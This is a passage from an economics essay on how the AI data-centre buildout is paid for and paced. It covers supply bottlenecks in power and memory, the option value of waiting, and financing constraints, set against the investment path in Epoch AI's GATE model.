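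Their own estimates imply that partial adjustment would fit the earlier years badly. They calculate that the first AI boom raised the five firms' desired capital from $620 billion to $1,669 billion. Under partial adjustment, with a quarter of the capital wearing out each year, the firms' investment would have fallen from about $505 billion in the first year to $476 billion in the second and $456 billion in the third. Actual spending rose from $226 billion in 2024 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026.

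The simplest explanation for the accelerating investment is that firms got good news more than once. If they raised their expectations every year, the amount of capital they wanted kept rising, and investment could accelerate even with quadratic adjustment costs. A cost of changing the investment rate would also help explain the acceleration, because it makes spending start low and climb. But after a single shock, such a cost usually makes spending grow fastest at the beginning, so it doesn't easily explain growth rates that rise from 51% to 98%.

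Because data centers take years to build, a single decision to invest can cause spending to accelerate. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt data center campus costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure, and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Suppose a company spreads the building and power costs evenly over two years, then buys the equipment in the third. Its annual spending would rise from $1.3 billion in the first two years to $5.6 billion in the third, although it decided everything at the start. If many companies began such projects in 2024, total spending could surge in 2026 without any further good news about AI.

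Wachter and Wachter leave open how to model adjustment costs in an industry where manufacturing lead times and power supply matter so much. A realistic model would probably need to include construction delays as well as a cost of expanding quickly.

### Waiting for power

Getting power is often the slowest part of building a data center. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that securing grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years, and that electricity is the limiting factor for construction in many places. Developers can't easily avoid the wait by converting older data centers, because a rack of ordinary servers used 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a modern AI rack can use 80 to 120 and often needs liquid cooling.

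Some developers generate their own electricity, but the equipment is scarce too. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that by July 2026 GE Vernova was taking reservations for turbines to be delivered in 2031. One gigawatt (GW) of its 116 GW backlog could run five of Van Nieuwerburgh's campuses, though data centers are only some of the company's customers. Its competitor Siemens Energy had a backlog of close to 70 GW and lead times of three years or more, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*.

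Gas turbine prices have also risen. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*, describes buyers reserving factory slots years ahead. A 50% increase does little to discourage them, because power is a small part of the total cost. If the $0.4 billion of power infrastructure in Van Nieuwerburgh's example cost 50% more, the whole campus would cost only 2.4% more, and without power the other $7.8 billion of investment would earn nothing. Buyers would accept a much larger price increase before giving up a project, so they mostly wait instead.

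Manufacturers are expanding production, but slowly compared with AI's growth. Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are increasing output, while Italy's Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market. Siemens Energy also plans a 50% increase by 2030 in its capacity to make transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between the grid and its users. That increase is about 11% a year, whereas Epoch AI expects AI's energy use to grow by about 60% a year.

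AI data centers can grow faster than their suppliers for a while because they still use a small share of the world's electricity, so they can take equipment that would otherwise have gone to other customers. Epoch AI projects that they will use only about 1% to 2% of the world's electricity in 2030. GATE's planner would run out of equipment to divert much sooner, since it plans to expand compute several times over in its first year.

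Construction delays also weaken the case for the planner's spending. At a required return of 34%, waiting two more years for the extra output cuts its value today by almost half. The delay might lower the required return somewhat, because consumption would recover more slowly, but the planner would still have much less reason to rush.

### How a shortage can raise spending

A shortage of one component can increase total spending even as it reduces the number of machines companies can buy. Suppose companies buy 100 servers a year for $100,000 each, including $20,000 for memory, and then decide to buy 200. If there were enough memory, they would spend $20 million. But memory makers can supply only enough for 120 servers, and buyers bid against one another until the memory in each server costs $100,000. Each server now costs $180,000, and 120 of them cost $21.6 million. The shortage has raised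 spending by 8% and cut the number of new servers by 40%.

This happens only if buyers expect each server to earn more than $180,000 and can't replace the memory with something cheaper. If they dropped out at a lower price, the shortage would reduce spending as well.

Something like this seems to be happening now. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, forecasts that large cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, partly because of higher memory prices. It also forecasts that memory will make up 47% of this spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

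Together, these forecasts imply that spending on everything except memory will fall in 2027. If total spending in 2025 was 100, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but the part spent on things other than memory would fall from 105 to 95, or about 9%. If the companies bought memory and everything else in the same proportions as in 2026, and other prices stayed the same, memory prices would have to rise about 2.4-fold. The companies may also put more memory in each server, which would make the price increase smaller. Still, the 50% increase in spending does not mean a 50% increase in new computing power.

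Higher prices may also explain some of the acceleration that Wachter and Wachter found in the investment data. They treat dollar spending as real investment because general inflation is low, but general inflation is a poor measure of changes in memory prices.

A price increase of this kind differs from the adjustment cost in GATE, which is real output used up by expanding quickly. When a cloud company pays more for the same memory chip, much of the extra money is profit for the memory maker, whose owners can spend it. Under GATE's formula, if the world adds 50% to its compute in a year, the last chip costs 8 times the frictionless price to supply, and the average chip costs 3.75 times the frictionless price. If every chip sold for the same price, buyers would pay 8 times the frictionless price for all of them, and more than half of their spending would be profit for suppliers. Company accounts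 would then overstate what the expansion cost society.

The memory shortage also shows that AI companies have been getting supplies that would otherwise go to phones and PCs. In December 2026, the market research firm IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the world's available memory capacity. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, the lowest number since 2012. IDC expects PC shipments to fall by 13.9% and 11.2% in the same years. *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (IDC, 2026) attributes that quarter's fall to memory costs.

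AI companies can take over existing production much faster than anyone can build new factories, which helps explain how AI computing power has grown so quickly. But if AI already uses half of the world's memory capacity, taking the rest would only double AI's supply. After that, AI's use of memory could grow only as fast as the memory industry's capacity. IDC expects memory supply to stay limited through 2027, with new capacity going to AI and other servers first. It expects no relief for phone and PC makers until the second half of 2028.

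## Risk aversion, irreversibility and the value of waiting

A company that could get all the chips and power connections it wanted today might still hold off on building. It may expect lower earnings from AI than optimists expect. It may expect good earnings on average but dislike the risk of a large loss. Or it may gain by waiting a year to see how AI turns out, because it can't get its money back once it has built. People often call all three "uncertainty about AI", but they affect investment differently, and a model can include one without the others.

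### Building now or waiting a year

Suppose a data center costs $100 million and takes a year to build. When it is finished, it will be worth $180 million if demand for AI is strong and $60 million if demand is weak, with equal odds. At a discount rate of 10%, building now is worth, in millions of dollars,

(0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60) / 1.1 − 100 ≈ 9

Under the usual rule, which is to invest whenever the expected benefits exceed the cost, the company should build. But it could also wait a year, find out whether demand is strong, and start building only if it is. The data center would then be ready a year later, so its value needs another year of discounting:

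0.5 × (180 / 1.1 − 100) / 1.1 ≈ 29

Waiting is worth $20 million more because the company never pays $100 million for a data center worth $60 million. This $20 million is the option value of waiting. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of building now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 29 |
| Odds of strong demand fall to 40% | −2 | 23 |
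| Investors dislike the risk and require a 25% return | −4 | 18 |
| Outcomes spread out to 220 and 20 | 9 | 45 |
| Owner can sell for 100 if demand is weak | 27 | 29 |

Worse odds or a higher required return would make building now a loss. Spreading out the outcomes leaves the average at $120 million, so building now is worth as much as before, but waiting is worth much more. In the last row, the company can get its $100 million back after bad news, which makes building now almost as good as waiting, so irreversibility causes nearly all of the option value.

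Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives a similar example of a factory that would earn $300 if the firm built it now and $386 if the firm waited. Investors can diversify away all the risk, so they ask for no extra return. The firm would still do better to wait even if it could hedge against falling prices in a futures market. The gain from waiting therefore doesn't depend on risk aversion.

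### How far benefits must exceed costs

In a model where a project's benefits and cost both fluctuate continuously, McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that a firm may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* made this approach standard. If the cost is fixed, the firm should invest when

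value / cost ≥ b / (b − 1)

b = ½ − (r − d) / σ² + √( ((r − d) / σ² − ½)² + 2r / σ² )

Here r is the safe interest rate, σ is the yearly volatility of the project's value, and d is the income the firm gives up by waiting a year, as a share of that value. If r and d are both 4% and σ is 20%, b is 2, so the benefits must be twice the cost. Doubling the volatility to 40% raises the required ratio to 3.7. If volatility stays at 40% but d rises to 20%, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

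AI data centers probably have both high volatility and a high cost of delay. Nobody knows what they will be worth in five years, but a company that waits while compute is scarce gives up a lot of income. The theory alone therefore doesn't determine how cautious AI companies should be.

A rough calculation can indicate whether caution explains the gap between GATE's $25 trillion and actual spending. Suppose GATE's planner stopped buying chips when the last one was worth twice its cost, instead of exactly its cost. Spending rises with about the fourth power of the number of chips added, and the cost of the last chip with the third. If the value of the last chip stayed the same, the stricter rule would therefore divide spending by about 2.5 (2^(4/3)). The planner would still spend about $10 trillion, 26 times what the five largest builders invested in 2025. If the last chip had to be worth 3.7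 times its cost, the planner would spend about $4 trillion.

### Waiting while rivals build

Competition can remove the reason to wait. If rivals would take more than about 69% of the profit from the delayed data center, waiting would be worth less than $9 million and the company should build now. Because the building cost stays at $100 million, rivals could do this by reducing the data center's value by only 27%, from $180 million to $132 million. With many competitors, the value of waiting can shrink until firms build projects that barely cover their cost.

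Standard models of two competing firms predict that both invest earlier than is efficient, because each wants to be first. But *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* finds that firms can also invest too late if moving second is an advantage, because each waits for the other to invest.

Both situations seem to exist in AI. Early buyers of gas turbines get ahead in the queue, but rivals soon copy new AI models. Competition is therefore more likely to bring forward spending on sites and power than spending on research. It does not speed up investment in GATE, because the model's planner has no rivals.

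### Uncertainty in GATE

An optional add-on to GATE replaces the planner's perfect foresight about automation with several possible curves relating compute to the share of tasks AI can do, each with its own probability. The curves are identical at first. One of them continues to full automation, while the others flatten out at a ceiling, such as 30% of tasks. The planner chooses the plan that gives the highest average welfare:

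expected welfare = sum over all curves of (probability of the curve × welfare if it is true)

The planner can rule out a curve only by training a model large enough to show that it is wrong. With a 30% ceiling, the curves separate at roughly 10^32 effective operations, about two million times the size of the largest training run at the start of the simulation. In *GATE*, the true curve is always the one that reaches full automation, so the planner's doubts eventually prove unfounded.

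Potlogea and Ho used this add-on in the rerun that cut initial AI investment from 24% of GWP to about 15%. They gave the planner a 50% chance that automation is capped at 30% and a 50% chance of full automation, and set the R&D wedge to 10. The wedge barely changes investment by itself, so most of the cut must come from uncertainty about automation.

That cut reflects both a lower expected return and risk aversion. The possible ceiling makes AI less valuable on average, whatever the planner's attitude to risk. Risk aversion reduces investment further because AI is most valuable in the future where people are already richest. If consumption were four times as high with full automation as with the ceiling, the planner would value an extra dollar in the richer future as much as 13 cents in the poorer one.

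In the pessimistic case, automation stops at 30% of tasks, but that is still enough for very fast growth in GATE, so even a planner who was sure of this ceiling could have good reason to invest heavily. The curves are also the same up to 30%, so early investment produces the same automation whichever curve is true.

A planner who didn't know when automation would begin would face a more serious risk. Epoch AI leaves out curves on which automation begins at a different point, arguing that observations would immediately rule out any curve that departed early from the true one. This argument is weaker for the starting threshold, because the planner would learn that the threshold was higher than expected only after paying for training runs about 200 times larger than the first and seeing no new automation.

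### News that comes only from investing

Waiting teaches GATE's planner nothing, because all news about automation comes from training larger models. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, analyzes investments of this kind. In one example, a firm pays $1 for the first phase of a project that will be worth $2.80 when it is complete. There is a 50% chance that the first phase finishes the project and a 50% chance that a second phase, costing $4, is needed. The expected cost of completing the project is $3, so it looks like a bad investment. But the firm can stop after the first phase if the second turns out to be necessary, which makes the opportunity worth

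0.5 × 2.80 − 1 = $0.40

The firm should start, since investing is the only way to find out the cost. Uncertainty of this kind can make investment more attractive.

Pindyck contrasts this with news that arrives whether or not the firm invests. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today, but next year its cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal odds. With an interest rate of zero, investing now earns $0.20. Waiting and investing only if the cost falls earns $0.60 on average.

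Companies learn what larger models can do by training them. But they don't need to buy more chips first to learn how quickly customers adopt AI, what governments allow, or whether more efficient algorithms arrive. GATE's add-on leaves out the option value of waiting for this information, so it may understate how cautious a well-informed planner would be.

It may understate the caution of companies even more. Somebody has to train a very large model before anyone can learn what it can do, but each company can wait for a rival to pay for the training. Learning by investing also supports spending in stages more than spending everything at once. In Pindyck's example, the firm risks $1 of a possible $5 before it decides whether to continue. GATE's planner, by contrast, spends 15% of the world's output in the first year, long before it can tell whether automation has a limit.

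### How much of the money a company could get back

The option value of waiting depends on how much a company can recover after bad news. If the company has built a data center, it can resell the computing equipment, rent it out or move it to other work. That equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's example campus. The building and power infrastructure can serve several generations of chips. But the company cannot recover the electricity, staff time and months of chip use that go into a training run. If the resulting model is already out of date, the company has almost nothing to sell.

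A company can also limit its risk by building the site and securing power first, then deciding two years later whether to buy the chips. If AI has disappointed by then, the company has only about a third of the total cost at risk and can try to sell the site.

Chips lose much of their value within a few years. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article by a used-hardware dealer, reports that Nvidia A100 chips bought for $10,000 to $15,000 in 2023 were reselling for $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026. That is a fall of about 70%, or roughly a third each year. These figures are weak evidence because they come from a dealer. Selling used chips should be getting easier, since SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported the launch of a marketplace for them in July.

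Rental prices suggest that old chips stay useful much longer. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after Nvidia introduced the chip. When a contract for some of its newer H100s ended in 2025, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

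H100 rents have even risen at times. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that they rose 22% in one month, to $3.28 an hour in early September, because companies that couldn't get newer chips rented old ones. By late November the rent was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), while Nvidia's newer B200 cost $9.52. These figures are approximate. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised rent of $3.53, well above the index based on transactions.

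At $2.95 an hour, an H100 in constant use would earn about $26,000 a year. At the purchase price GATE assumes, it could pay for itself in less than two years, not counting electricity, staff and the building. Fast payback makes an investment less risky even if the chip has little resale value, because the owner has less money left to lose when bad news arrives.

Accountants disagree about how long chips last. The investor Michael Burry estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 because they overestimate how long their chips last. 李 reports in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* that Amazon has shortened the assumed life of its data center equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI. But Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, doesn't find the companies' estimates unreasonable. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old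 Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can still work without having earned enough to justify its purchase.

The larger problem is that this evidence comes from a shortage. The option value of waiting depends on what chips would be worth if demand for AI turned out to be weak, and high rents in 2026 are weak evidence of that. Pindyck's 1990 paper gives the similar example of a steel plant. Its owner can sell it to another steel company, but gains little by doing so when demand for steel has fallen, because the plant is then worth less to every buyer. AI chips would have the same problem in an AI slump. A company whose own plans fail can recover much of its money by selling its chips if the rest of the industry is doing well, but the industry as a whole has no one else to sell to.

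Some AI executives have described this danger. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if the company bought compute expecting revenue to keep growing tenfold, and that growth came a year late, it could go bankrupt. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Patel in November 2025 that he had not wanted to get stuck with too much of one generation of chips. A year later, as Rajgopal reports, Nadella argued that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. If he is right, buying early is less dangerous than it seemed.

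### Building early to be ready for a breakthrough

Uncertainty can also be a reason to build now, if doing so creates an option to grow later. A company with spare sites and power could expand quickly after a breakthrough, while competitors waited years for turbines and grid connections.

In the worked example, suppose that if demand is strong, a company that already owns a data center can expand it right away and make an additional profit that a company that waited would miss. Building now becomes the better choice if this additional profit is more than about $44 million. That is large for a $100 million project, but it may be realistic where the wait for power is several years.

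The argument is stronger for land, buildings and power than for chips. A site stays mostly useful while its owner waits for a breakthrough, but chips fall further behind newer ones every year. A company that mainly wanted to be ready could secure more sites than it needed and leave some empty.

Wachter and Wachter include the possibility of future breakthroughs through what they call the "boom option value":

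boom option value = (1 − p) + p × B^(1 − α)

where p is the chance of a productivity boom next year, B is the factor by which a boom multiplies productivity, and α is the exponent on capital in the production formula. The amount of capital that a firm wants is proportional to this value raised to the power 1 / (1 − α). With their boom size of 2.7 and, for illustration, an α of one-third, a 50% chance of a boom makes the firm want 78% more capital than it would with no chance. A 4% chance makes it want 6% more.

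Despite the name, this effect comes from higher expected productivity, and uncertainty slightly reduces it. A 50% chance of a boom raises expected productivity by 85%, and the firm wants 78% more capital. If it knew productivity would rise by exactly 85%, it would want 85% more. The formula assumes that any capital that hasn't worn out is still worth its full cost, whether or not the boom arrives. This makes investment reversible, so a firm in the model has nothing to gain by waiting for news.

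### AI shares as insurance against AI

GATE's planner dislikes the risk of investing in AI because AI pays off most when everyone is richer. For a worker who might lose a job to AI, shares in AI companies could instead serve as insurance, because they would rise just as the worker's income fell. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote from Chen's outline, develops this idea.

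In the model's main example, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI that raises the world's consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households. Their consumption falls by 25%. With a risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to them as before. If their share had not changed, it would have been worth only a fifth as much. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, and their dividends more than triple.

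Households are therefore willing to pay more for AI shares. If the yearly chance of a leap is 1%, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If the chance is 0.1%, the ratios are almost the same, at 10.4 and 9.8. A risk of extinction weakens the effect, because households do not benefit from dividends if they do not survive. With a 20% chance that a leap causes extinction, AI shares trade at 20.5 times their dividends instead of 26.5.

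High share prices make it cheaper for AI companies to raise money, so the more people dislike risk, the more these companies might invest. GATE can't produce this result because it models only a single household.

The strength of the effect in practice is uncertain. Chen's model determines share prices but not how much companies invest. It also assumes that the household at risk of losing income sets share prices, while many workers own few shares or none. The insurance is only partial, since households in the model can't buy founders' stakes or shares in private AI companies.

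Chen argues that this lack of insurance could lead people to oppose AI even if its total benefits exceeded its costs. In one example, a good outcome for households is more than twice as likely as a bad one, yet very risk-averse households would give up 1% of their consumption forever to stop AI development. Chen acknowledges in the preface that the general result is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk. The example includes a 5% extinction risk and assigns extinction a welfare of zero, but the formula assigns a negative welfare to every level of consumption. Extinction therefore counts as better than any life, so the example is poor evidence of how real households would choose.

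## How a financing limit changes an investment model

GATE's planner doesn't need anyone to lend it money, so it can invest any output that households don't consume. Epoch AI offers three optional settings that restrain the model, but none of them limits financing. *GATE* notes that modelers could impose further constraints on the planner. Potlogea and Ho list reasons why actual investment is so far below $25 trillion, including conformism and a dislike of gambles with unknown odds, but they don't mention financing.

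### When financing makes no difference

Economists often leave lenders out of investment models. *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (Modigliani and Miller, 1958) gives the classic justification, which is that in perfect markets, a company's total value depends on what its assets earn and not on how it divides those earnings between lenders and shareholders. Suppose two companies expect the same income, but the one with debts has a higher total value. Its shareholders could sell their shares, borrow money themselves, and buy shares in the debt-free company. They would carry the same debt as before and receive more income. Investors would keep doing this until the two values were equal.

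The same reasoning applies to new projects. In one of Modigliani and Miller's examples, investors require a 10% return for a company's kind of risk, and the company can borrow $100 at 4% for a project that earns 8%. Although the project earns more than the loan's interest, it adds only $80 to the company's value and $100 to its debts, so shareholders lose $20. A project earning 12% would gain them about $20, whether the company borrowed, used its profits or sold new shares. *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, 1988) describes a firm's investment in such a world as independent of its financial condition.

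AI investment breaks several of Modigliani and Miller's assumptions. They assume that investors agree on expected returns, but investors in AI disagree widely. Their proof relies on trading shares that anyone can buy, and some AI laboratories are private. They also treat the cost of bankruptcy as a minor qualification, though it may not be minor for a laboratory whose researchers could leave within weeks.

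"The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment" (Modigliani and Miller, 1958) studied 43 electric utilities and 42 oil companies and found that their cost of capital was almost unrelated to how much debt they had. These were established businesses, so the result is weak evidence about a company that borrows against revenue it doesn't have yet. A footnote in the paper describes a financing limit. Very high interest rates can push a borrower into bankruptcy, so lenders respond to growing debts mostly by adding restrictions, and eventually refuse to lend more.

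### Cash flow and the loan share

In the simplest version of a limit, lenders fund a fixed share of each project and the firm pays the rest from its cash flow:

maximum investment = cash flow / (1 − loan share)

The table takes $600 billion of yearly cash flow as an illustration.

| Loan share | Maximum investment | Yearly interest at 5% | Fall in asset value that wipes out the firm's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
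| 0% | $0.6 trillion | None | 100% |
| 50% | $1.2 trillion | $30 billion | 50% |
| 70% | $2 trillion | $70 billion | 30% |
| 90% | $6 trillion | $270 billion | 10% |
| 97.6% | $25 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 2.4% |

To invest GATE's $25 trillion, firms would have to borrow about 98% of it. The interest alone would be twice their cash flow, and a small fall in the value of the assets would leave lenders with a loss. Firms could borrow less by selling new shares, but to cut the loan share to 70%, they would have to raise $6.9 trillion that way.

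In 2025, the five largest builders had $600 billion of cash flow and could have paid for their $381 billion of investment without borrowing, so lenders did not necessarily hold AI investment down that year. A financing limit is more relevant to laboratories with little cash flow and to the larger amounts forecast for 2026. BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) predicts that investment needs will push firms from operating cash flow toward debt.

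Caballero, in *Collateral and Amplification*, a set of MIT lecture notes, writes the effect of most financing limits as

return on the last dollar invested = interest rate + λ

where λ is positive if the firm can't raise all the money it wants. If the interest rate is 5% and the firm has to stop while its next project would still earn 20%, λ is 15 percentage points. GATE's R&D wedge also makes the planner stop early, but the wedge is a fixed number. λ is zero when cash is plentiful and rises in a slump.

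### Borrowing against chips

The loan share itself can change, because lenders care what they could sell if the borrower stopped paying. In Kiyotaki and Moore (1997), in *Credit Cycles*, farmers borrow to buy land that yields nothing without their particular skills. A farmer can threaten to stop working and bargain the debt down to what the land would fetch. Lenders foresee this, so they lend only as much as next year's land price will cover, including interest. The farmer pays the rest:

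land the farmer can hold = net worth / (price today − price next year / (1 + interest rate))

At 5% interest, a lender would advance about $95 against $100 of land that keeps its value, so a farmer could buy $21 of land for each dollar of their own money. The lender would advance only $67 against $100 of chips that lose 30% of their value in a year, so a firm could buy $3 of chips for each dollar of its own. If lenders came to expect a 50% loss, they would advance $48. A firm with $600 billion of its own could then buy $1.1 trillion of chips instead of $1.8 trillion, even if its earnings hadn't changed.

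A long loan can leave a firm owing more than its chips are worth. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that a data center's economic life may be shorter than the term of its financing when chip generations change quickly. Suppose a firm borrows $70 against $100 of chips and repays $7 a year for ten years. If the chips are worth $49 after two years, the firm still owes $56. A cautious lender would want the money back within three or four years, which the firm can manage only if AI earns money soon.

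Chip suppliers can make their chips better collateral by guaranteeing their resale value, as the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes. Lenders may also rely on borrowers' long-term contracts with AI customers. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) argues that these contracts don't remove the feedback, because doubts about them would lower companies' valuations and so limit their borrowing.

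Debt magnifies a firm's losses when asset prices fall. A firm with $300 of chips and $200 of debt has a net worth of $100. If chip prices fall by 10%, its net worth falls by 30%, and it can afford only much smaller down payments. If many firms cut their purchases or sell chips at once, prices fall further.

In Kiyotaki and Moore's model, this loop can be very strong. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and a 1% fall in the cost of holding land reduces the land available to farmers by 1%, because other users keep more of it. A surprise 1% loss in one harvest then lowers the price of land by 1% and the amount farmers hold by 11%. The shortfall in their holdings halves each year after that. Without the borrowing limit, the bad harvest would not affect the price of land or how much farmers hold. The 11% indicates a strong effect but may not be precise, because it comes from a linear approximation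 that is accurate only for small changes.

Chips would probably produce a weaker loop than land. The price of land depends on all its future earnings, so a long slump lowers that price a lot today, while an old chip has only a few years of earnings left. Kiyotaki and Moore also study an asset with no resale value, which firms have to buy with their own money. Firms then have less debt, so a shock does less immediate damage, but its effects last longer because firms can rebuild only from earnings. *The AI investment race* presents a more pessimistic view of AI hardware, with a model that includes forced sales of specialized equipment during a bust and losses that grow with debt.

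### Whether investment that follows cash flow proves a limit

It is hard to tell from company accounts whether a firm is short of money. Fazzari and colleagues looked at how closely firms' investment moves with cash flow, and found the strongest link among firms that, according to their model, were most likely to have trouble raising outside money. They took this as evidence of financing limits.

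Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales challenged this interpretation in 1997. They read the annual reports of 49 firms that the earlier study had classed as likely to be constrained, and judged that in about 85% of cases the firm could have invested more that year. The firms that seemed least constrained had the strongest link between cash flow and investment. Fazzari and his coauthors replied in 2000 that this way of sorting firms was flawed, partly because a constrained firm may hold spare cash as a precaution.

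When a cloud company's AI revenue jumps, it has more money to spend and a better reason to build, so its investment could rise even if it could borrow freely. A modeler therefore can't infer the loan share just from how closely capital spending has followed cash flow since 2023. A rise in advertising revenue unrelated to AI would be a cleaner test. If the company then built more data centers, lack of money had probably been holding it back, though its managers might simply like spending spare cash.

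### What a limit does to a simulated path

Suppose firms want to invest $25 trillion a year but can invest only $2 trillion, with $600 billion of cash flow and a 70% loan share. Each dollar they invest raises their yearly cash flow by some amount from the next year on, after loan payments and the replacement of worn-out chips. While the limit binds,

yearly growth of investment = added cash flow per dollar invested / (1 − loan share)

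If each dollar invested adds 10 cents to cash flow, investment grows from $2 trillion by 33% a year and reaches $25 trillion after about nine years. At 20 cents it takes about five years, and at 5 cents about sixteen. If AI adds nothing to cash flow, investment stays at $2 trillion, however valuable everyone expects AI to be later.

That last case matters for GATE, where training runs have to grow about 200-fold before they bring any benefit. Firms that could borrow only against current earnings would have to pay for this growth out of their other businesses. Unlike a rule of thumb, a financing limit only caps investment, so firms that expected poor returns would still invest less than the limit allowed.

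In GATE, a financing limit might cut spending much more than it delayed automation. Under the model's adjustment-cost formula, spending $20 trillion on chips in the first year adds about 512% to the stock, and spending $2 trillion adds about 266%. Cutting spending by 90% thus reduces the number of new chips by only about half. If the planner kept spending $2 trillion a year, before the end of the second year it would have as many chips as a planner with no limit has after the first. This result depends on GATE's very steep adjustment costs. If chips were easier to supply, the same limit would cause a longer delay.

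A financing limit also makes the effects of a temporary cash flow shortfall last. The table continues the example with 10 cents of added cash flow per dollar. In the second row, cash flow is 25% lower than expected in year 1 only. In the third row, lenders also reduce their share to 60% that year before returning to 70%.

| Investment, in billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
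| No disappointment | 2,000 | 2,667 | 3,556 |
| Cash flow 25% lower in year 1 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 3,333 |
| Cash flow and loan share both lower in year 1 | 1,125 | 2,375 | 3,167 |

After one bad year, investment stays about 6% below its original path for as long as the financing limit restricts it, or 11% below if lenders also lend less. Firms that could borrow freely would ignore the bad year if they knew it was temporary.

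### Growth models of AI that include financing

No published growth simulation of AI seems to combine a borrowing limit with realistic dollar amounts. Adding a borrowing limit to GATE would take some work because the model has no prices, so there is no AI revenue to borrow against. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five largest builders risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending, but in the Wachter and Wachter model, firms can always raise money.

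The closest match is a theoretical model by Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. Firms in it reinvest part of their profits and raise outside money, up to a fixed multiple of their capital:

growth in capital = reinvested profit + outside finance − financing cost − depreciation − operating costs

outside finance ≤ λmax × capital

Jafari and his coauthors prove that capital can then grow at most exponentially in the long run, provided that financing has a positive cost and profits have diminishing returns. This rules out capital reaching infinity in a finite time, but it still allows very fast growth, such as capital doubling every month. AI capability can still have runaway growth in the model if improvements speed up later improvements enough. Firms in the model never have to repay what they raise, so they can't build up debts or default,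 and falling asset prices don't tighten the financing limit.

*Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) makes the cost of funds depend on who owns the wealth and has no borrowing limit. Workers spend all their wages, while owners of capital save a larger share as they get richer. When AI takes over work, income moves to the owners, who save more, and this eventually lowers the return that investors require. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of capital. If investors are confident, share prices jump, which finances a boom that leads to the high level. Interest rates stay fairly high early in the boom and fall sharply only later, so investors have to stay confident until funding becomes cheap. If they lose confidence, the economy can fall back to the low level.

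Higher borrowing costs or faster obsolescence can remove the high level. The terms on which companies raise money can therefore determine whether a lasting AI boom is possible, as well as how long it takes.

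## How AI capital spending has been paid for

Through 2024, the largest technology companies paid for most of their capital spending with operating cash flow, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* Operating cash flow is the cash a company's ordinary business brings in before it pays for long-lived assets. In 2025, capital spending by the five largest builders of data centers was about 64% of their operating cash flow. The equity research firm Arete projects that the ratio will be close to 100% in 2026, according to *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026).

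Some of these companies have already passed 100%. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Amazon generated $42.4 billion in cash in the quarter that ended in September 2026 and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, a ratio of 182%. It also reports a latest ratio of about 123% for Oracle and a shortfall of $9.1 billion for Alphabet. The companies can still be very profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over many years, but they need the cash when they build it.

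### From cash to bonds

The five companies issued about $120 billion of corporate bonds in 2025, Chicago Booth reports, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. They passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. By early August, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle alone had issued roughly $194 billion (Prior, 2026, *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels*). In the eight days from October 29, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed another $50 billion and €15 billion.

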